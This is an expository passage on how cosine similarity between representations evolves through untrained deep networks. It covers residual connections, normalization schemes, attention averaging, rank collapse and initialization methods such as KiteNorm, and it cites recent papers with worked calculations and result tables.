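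Suppose two unit inputs with cosine $\rho$ pass through a residual block with a wide ReLU branch, whose output also has an expected squared length of 1. The expected inner product of the block's outputs is $\rho+\hat\sigma(\rho)$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the ReLU's dual activation. Each output has an expected squared length of 2, so their cosine is about $(\rho+\hat\sigma(\rho))/2$. The inputs $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$, rescaled to length 1, have cosine 0.6, so their output cosine is about $(0.6+0.678)/2=0.639$, compared with 0.678 without the residual connection.

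In this example the squared length doubles with every block, so deep networks also need some form of normalization. The original transformer of 2017 used post-norm, which rescales the sum $x+f(x)$. Most current models use pre-norm, which rescales only the branch's input and lets the sum grow. Under post-norm, every block applies the averaging rule above. Under pre-norm, each branch adds 1 to the squared length, which is $\ell+1$ after $\ell$ blocks, so

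$$\rho_{\ell+1}\approx\rho_\ell+\frac{\hat\sigma(\rho_\ell)-\rho_\ell}{\ell+2}.$$

The table applies these rules to two perpendicular inputs.

| Blocks | Plain ReLU layers | Residual, post-norm | Residual, pre-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Each post-norm block moves the cosine about half as far toward 1 as a plain layer does, so the collapse takes about twice as many blocks. In pre-norm networks, the steps shrink like $1/\ell$, and 100 blocks produce only about as much contraction as four plain layers. The cosine still tends to 1, but very slowly. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) derives recurrences for whole transformers that include this pre-norm rule as a special case.

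The calculation depends on the second matrix. With only one matrix, the branch would add ReLU outputs directly to the sum, so every block would add the component these outputs share along $(1,1,\dots,1)$. Everett (2026) shows in *Transforming Rank* that the average branch outputs of any two such blocks have a cosine of $1/\pi$. In simulations with 512 blocks of width 256, one direction held essentially all of the representations' squared length. With a second matrix, which sends each block's average in a different random direction, one direction held 70%.

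### Layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction. The division doesn't change the angles between vectors. Subtracting the mean removes the component along $(1,1,\dots,1)$, which after a random linear map accounts for only about $1/N$ of the squared length. In a transformer's usual arrangement, layer normalization therefore gives all vectors the same length and barely changes the cosines between them at initialization.

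Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023), in *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings*, prove that rescaling vectors to equal length never lowers their "isometry". They use the word in a different sense from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss literature. Their measure is highest when the vectors are perpendicular and equally long, whether or not any map has preserved distances. For two vectors it equals

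$$\frac{2\,\|x\|\,\|y\|\sin\theta}{\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2}.$$

For $(3,4)$ and $(50,0)$ this is 0.16. Rescaling both to length 1 raises it to 0.8, although the angle is still 53.1°.

Normalization does change angles if it comes directly after a ReLU, because subtracting the mean lowers positive cosines, just as zero-sum weights do. Joudaki and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-width limit, all cosines shrink to zero exponentially with the number of such layers. For the ReLU, each layer multiplies a small cosine by $\tfrac12/(1-1/\pi)\approx0.73$. The rate depends on the activation function, and in their experiments it correlated with how quickly networks trained.

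### Batch normalization

Batch normalization treats each neuron separately. It divides the neuron's outputs by their typical size over a batch of inputs, usually after subtracting their mean. A batch of two unit inputs, without the subtraction, is enough to show what this does to angles. Let $u$ and $v$ be a neuron's weighted sums for the two inputs. Normalization divides both by a multiple of $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, so the output cosine of a wide layer is close to

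$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{2uv}{u^2+v^2}\right]=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}\right],\qquad a=u+v,\quad b=u-v .$$

The variables $a$ and $b$ are independent Gaussians with variances proportional to $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$. Integrating over the direction of $(a,b)$ gives

$$\rho_{\text{out}}\approx\frac{\sqrt{1+\rho}-\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\sqrt{1+\rho}+\sqrt{1-\rho}}=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}.$$

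A cosine of 0.6 between two inputs falls to 0.33 after one layer and 0.17 after two, and then roughly halves with each further layer. Neurons that respond strongly to both inputs contribute most to the inputs' similarity, and batch normalization scales these neurons down.

Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, prove a result for larger batches and finite width, again with linear layers and no mean subtraction. They measure how far the table of inner products, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, is from that of $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length. After $\ell$ further layers of $N$ neurons, the expected gap is at most

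$$2\Big(1-\frac{2\alpha}3\Big)^{\ell}+\frac{3n}{\alpha\sqrt N},$$

provided that the smallest singular value of the normalized batch stays above $\alpha$ in every layer. This $\alpha$ cannot exceed $1/\sqrt n$, and the gap itself never exceeds 1. The bound therefore says something only when $N$ is above $9n^3$, which is 9,000 neurons for a batch of ten. Simulations show the effect in much narrower networks. Two very similar inputs moved towards perpendicular in a network just 32 neurons wide, while in a network without batch normalization even perpendicular inputs became aligned.

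Batch normalization subtracts each neuron's mean over the batch, so the neuron's outputs sum to zero. If the output vectors for a batch of $n$ inputs are equally long, their average pairwise cosine is then exactly $-1/(n-1)$. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) finds that deep random networks with batch normalization arrange a batch in a highly symmetric pattern for most common nonlinearities.

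Such a pattern loses the original similarities, as a collapse does, but later layers can still tell the inputs apart. This seems to help training. Daneshmand and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 800 neurons per layer on CIFAR-10, without batch normalization, from initial weights chosen to make the last layers' outputs perpendicular. Unlike networks with ordinary initial weights, these did not train more slowly as depth increased.

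### Queries and keys

A transformer turns a text into a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments, and gives each a vector. Attention then compares positions. It multiplies the vector $x_i$ by a query matrix and each $x_j$ by a key matrix, both with $k$ rows, and computes the score

$$\frac{\langle W_Qx_i,\,W_Kx_j\rangle}{\sqrt k}.$$

The layer exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. It then averages the token vectors using these weights and multiplies the result by two more random matrices.

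If queries and keys shared one random matrix, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss argument would apply. The scores would approximate the inner products of the tokens up to a constant factor, and similar tokens would attend to each other before any training. But transformers draw $W_Q$ and $W_K$ independently, so

$$\mathbb E\,\langle W_Qx_i,W_Kx_j\rangle=x_i^{\mathsf T}\,\mathbb E[W_Q]^{\mathsf T}\,\mathbb E[W_K]\,x_j=0,$$

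even when $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the same vector. If all entries have variance $v$, each of the $k$ terms is a product of two independent Gaussians, and the score has standard deviation $v\,\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|$. This too is the same at every angle.

In a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, tokens have 768 coordinates, weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, and normalization gives each token a squared length of 768. The attention scores then have a standard deviation of $0.0004\times768\approx0.31$, so attention weights typically differ by about 30%. If the scores have standard deviation $s$ and the tokens are nearly perpendicular, an attention-weighted average of $T$ tokens reduces noise as much as an equal average of about $Te^{-s^2}$ tokens. Here that is 91% of $T$, so equal attention weights are a good approximation. If the initial weights had variance $1/d$ instead, $s$ would be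 1 and the figure would be only 37%.

The remaining matrices are random linear maps, which nearly preserve cosines. So an attention layer at initialization roughly averages over tokens, then applies a map of the kind the lemma describes.

### Similarity between sequences

The effect of averaging on similarity depends on which vectors one compares. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 2,000 sequences of independent Gaussian vectors into untrained 12-layer GPT-2-style models. For each pair of sequences, they computed the cosine between the final vectors at the last position, then averaged over pairs. They also removed either the attention blocks or the feedforward (MLP) blocks. A separate test used simplified ReLU blocks, without residual connections or normalization, and attention that takes a plain average.

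| Network | Mean cosine between sequences |
|---|---|
| 12 layers, attention and MLP | 0.46 |
| 12 layers, MLP only | 0.25 |
| 12 layers, attention only | 0.0001 |
| One simplified ReLU block | 0.31 |
| Two simplified ReLU blocks | 0.49 |
| One simplified ReLU block, then an average over 128 tokens | 0.98 |

The figures for one and two ReLU blocks are close to the infinite-width values for perpendicular inputs, $1/\pi\approx0.318$ and 0.494. The jump to 0.98 follows from a short calculation. After the ReLU block, suppose every token vector has length 1 and every pair has cosine $c$, whether or not the two tokens belong to the same sequence. The averages of two sequences then have inner product $c$. The squared length of each average is

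$$\frac{T+T(T-1)c}{T^2}=\frac{1+(T-1)c}{T},$$

so the cosine between the averages is $Tc/(1+(T-1)c)$. With $c=1/\pi$ this becomes

$$\frac{T}{T+\pi-1},$$

which is 0.984 for $T=128$. About 20 tokens are enough to reach 0.9. Averaging keeps the component that all tokens share and cancels most of the rest. If there is no shared component, as in the attention-only model, $c=0$ and the averages of two sequences remain perpendicular.

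The full model stays well below 0.98 because its residual connections keep each token's own vector in the sum. It also uses GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU that is almost linear near zero. Layer normalization raises the standard deviation of GELU's inputs from about 0.011 to 0.55, which is large enough for GELU's asymmetry to begin to matter.

This contraction biases the predictions of an untrained model. Li, Tong and colleagues found that a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens had the same top prediction for 10.2% of random sequences. That token changed with the random seed. They describe the bias as consistent across architectures, but in their small LLaMA-2-style model the most common top prediction accounted for at most 0.09% of sequences, compared with up to 6.75% in their GPT-2-style model of similar size.

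The activation function probably explains much of the difference. LLaMA models use SwiGLU, which multiplies an activation, $\text{SiLU}(u)$, by a second weighted sum $v$ from independent weights. Let $m(\rho)$ be the expected product of the two SiLU values for inputs with cosine $\rho$. The second weighted sums contribute a separate factor of $\rho$, so

$$\rho_{\text{out}}\approx\rho\,\frac{m(\rho)}{m(1)}\le\rho\qquad\text{for }\rho\ge0 .$$

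Perpendicular inputs stay perpendicular and positive cosines shrink, so a SwiGLU branch provides no shared component for attention to amplify.

### Similarity within a sequence

Tokens of the same sequence become alike even without an MLP, because attention gives them averages of the same vectors. In a language model, position $i$ averages only the first $i$ tokens. If the tokens start out perpendicular and equally long, the vectors at positions $i<j$ have cosine $\sqrt{i/j}$ after one such layer. In a long sequence, the mean cosine over all pairs is $2/3$, and a second averaging layer without residual connections raises it to 0.89. When Li, Tong and colleagues stacked 12 attention blocks, the similarity between tokens of the same sequence rose towards 1. Attention alone can therefore make the tokens of each sequence nearly identical while different sequences stay perpendicular.

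Researchers call the first of these effects rank collapse, because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one. With residual connections it follows a simple law. Let $t$ be the average cosine over all pairs of tokens in a sequence. The average of the tokens has squared length $t$, and nearly uniform attention adds roughly this vector, after a random linear map, to every token. That increases all inner products and all squared lengths by the same amount $st$, where $s$ is the strength of the attention branch. Hence

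$$t'=\frac{t+st}{1+st},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{t'}{1-t'}=(1+s)\,\frac t{1-t}.$$

This is the long-sequence limit of a formula that *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives for causal attention. The paper's initialization has $s=1/9$. Under post-norm, $s$ is the same in every layer, so 48 attention layers multiply $t/(1-t)$ by about 157 and raise an average similarity of 0.01 to about 0.61. Under pre-norm, $s$ is smaller in later layers because the length of the sum grows.

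Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, derive the same S-shaped curve differently. They model an attention-only post-norm transformer with many small steps and independent weights in every layer, and prove that $t$ nearly follows the logistic equation $\dot t=t(1-t)$ when attention is close to uniform and the dimension is large. Their analysis also suggests slowing the collapse by making the initial scores so large that each token attends to essentially one other token, which reduces the drift towards collapse to about $(1-t)/T$.

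### Causes and cures

Wang and colleagues tested whether averaging causes the rise in similarity. They subtracted the uniform average from the attention weights of an untrained 48-layer network, and most of the rise disappeared. The MLP blocks in their network slightly lowered similarity. The other experiments found that MLP blocks start the contraction, but they compared sequences and used GELU or ReLU, whereas Wang and colleagues compared tokens within a sequence and used SwiGLU.

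High similarity at initialization does not by itself prevent a network from training. With a peak learning rate of 0.0006, the 48-layer post-norm model trained stably for all 40,000 steps. At 0.0008 it collapsed at around step 2,644, and collapsed runs learned little more than how often each token occurs. Wang and colleagues argue that these runs fail to recover because the vectors entering each normalization grow. Dividing by a larger length shrinks the gradient during backpropagation, and under post-norm this affects the residual path as well as the branch. They do not explain what triggers the collapse at a particular step.

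Everett gives an explanation that does not involve attention. In networks made only of feedforward blocks, the input-output derivative loses rank in every branch, while the residual path preserves it. With post-norm, the ratio of branch to residual path stays constant, so the rank keeps falling with depth. With pre-norm, the ratio falls like $1/\sqrt\ell$ and the rank levels off. Everett tested both on CIFAR-10 over a range of depths and weight scales, and all the pre-norm networks trained. The post-norm networks fell towards the 10% accuracy of random guessing where the effective rank, a count of the directions with substantial singular values, had dropped to 1–2% of the width. The derivative collapses for a single input, so this can happen in post-norm networks even when there are no tokens to average.

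Both accounts favour a weaker branch, but Everett warns that blocks close to the identity may act like a collection of shallow networks instead of building on one another. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, nevertheless multiply each branch of a post-norm transformer with $L$ layers by $1/(2L)$. With 96 branches at this scale, the ReLU example above would raise the cosine of perpendicular inputs from 0 to only about 0.003. They also penalize variances above 1 before the normalization, because variance and token similarity rose together in their failing runs. In addition, they use a second normalization with learned scales. The table gives the best validation perplexity (lower is better) from three runs of 48-layer language models, with each method at its best learning rate.

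| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| KiteNorm | 19.08 |
| Pre-norm with branch inputs scaled down by depth | 19.83 |
| Pre-norm with GPT-2's initialization | 20.24 |
| KEEL, an earlier post-norm variant | 20.32 |
| Plain post-norm | 24.81 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, KiteNorm outperformed pre-norm, 14.93 to 15.46. The weak initial branches evidently did no lasting harm, perhaps because training can strengthen them through the learned scales. In a 96-layer model at a high learning rate, training diverged without the variance penalty, even with small branches.

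Low similarity does not guarantee easy training either. Alekseev compared pre-norm vision transformers with versions that replace layer normalization with a tanh-like function. In theory, token similarity approaches 1 with depth in the pre-norm models but levels off below 1 in the tanh-like models. Yet the pre-norm models trained at about the same speed at every depth tested, while the tanh-like models trained more slowly as depth increased and eventually failed to train. Gradients in the tanh-like models also grow much faster as they propagate back to the early layers.
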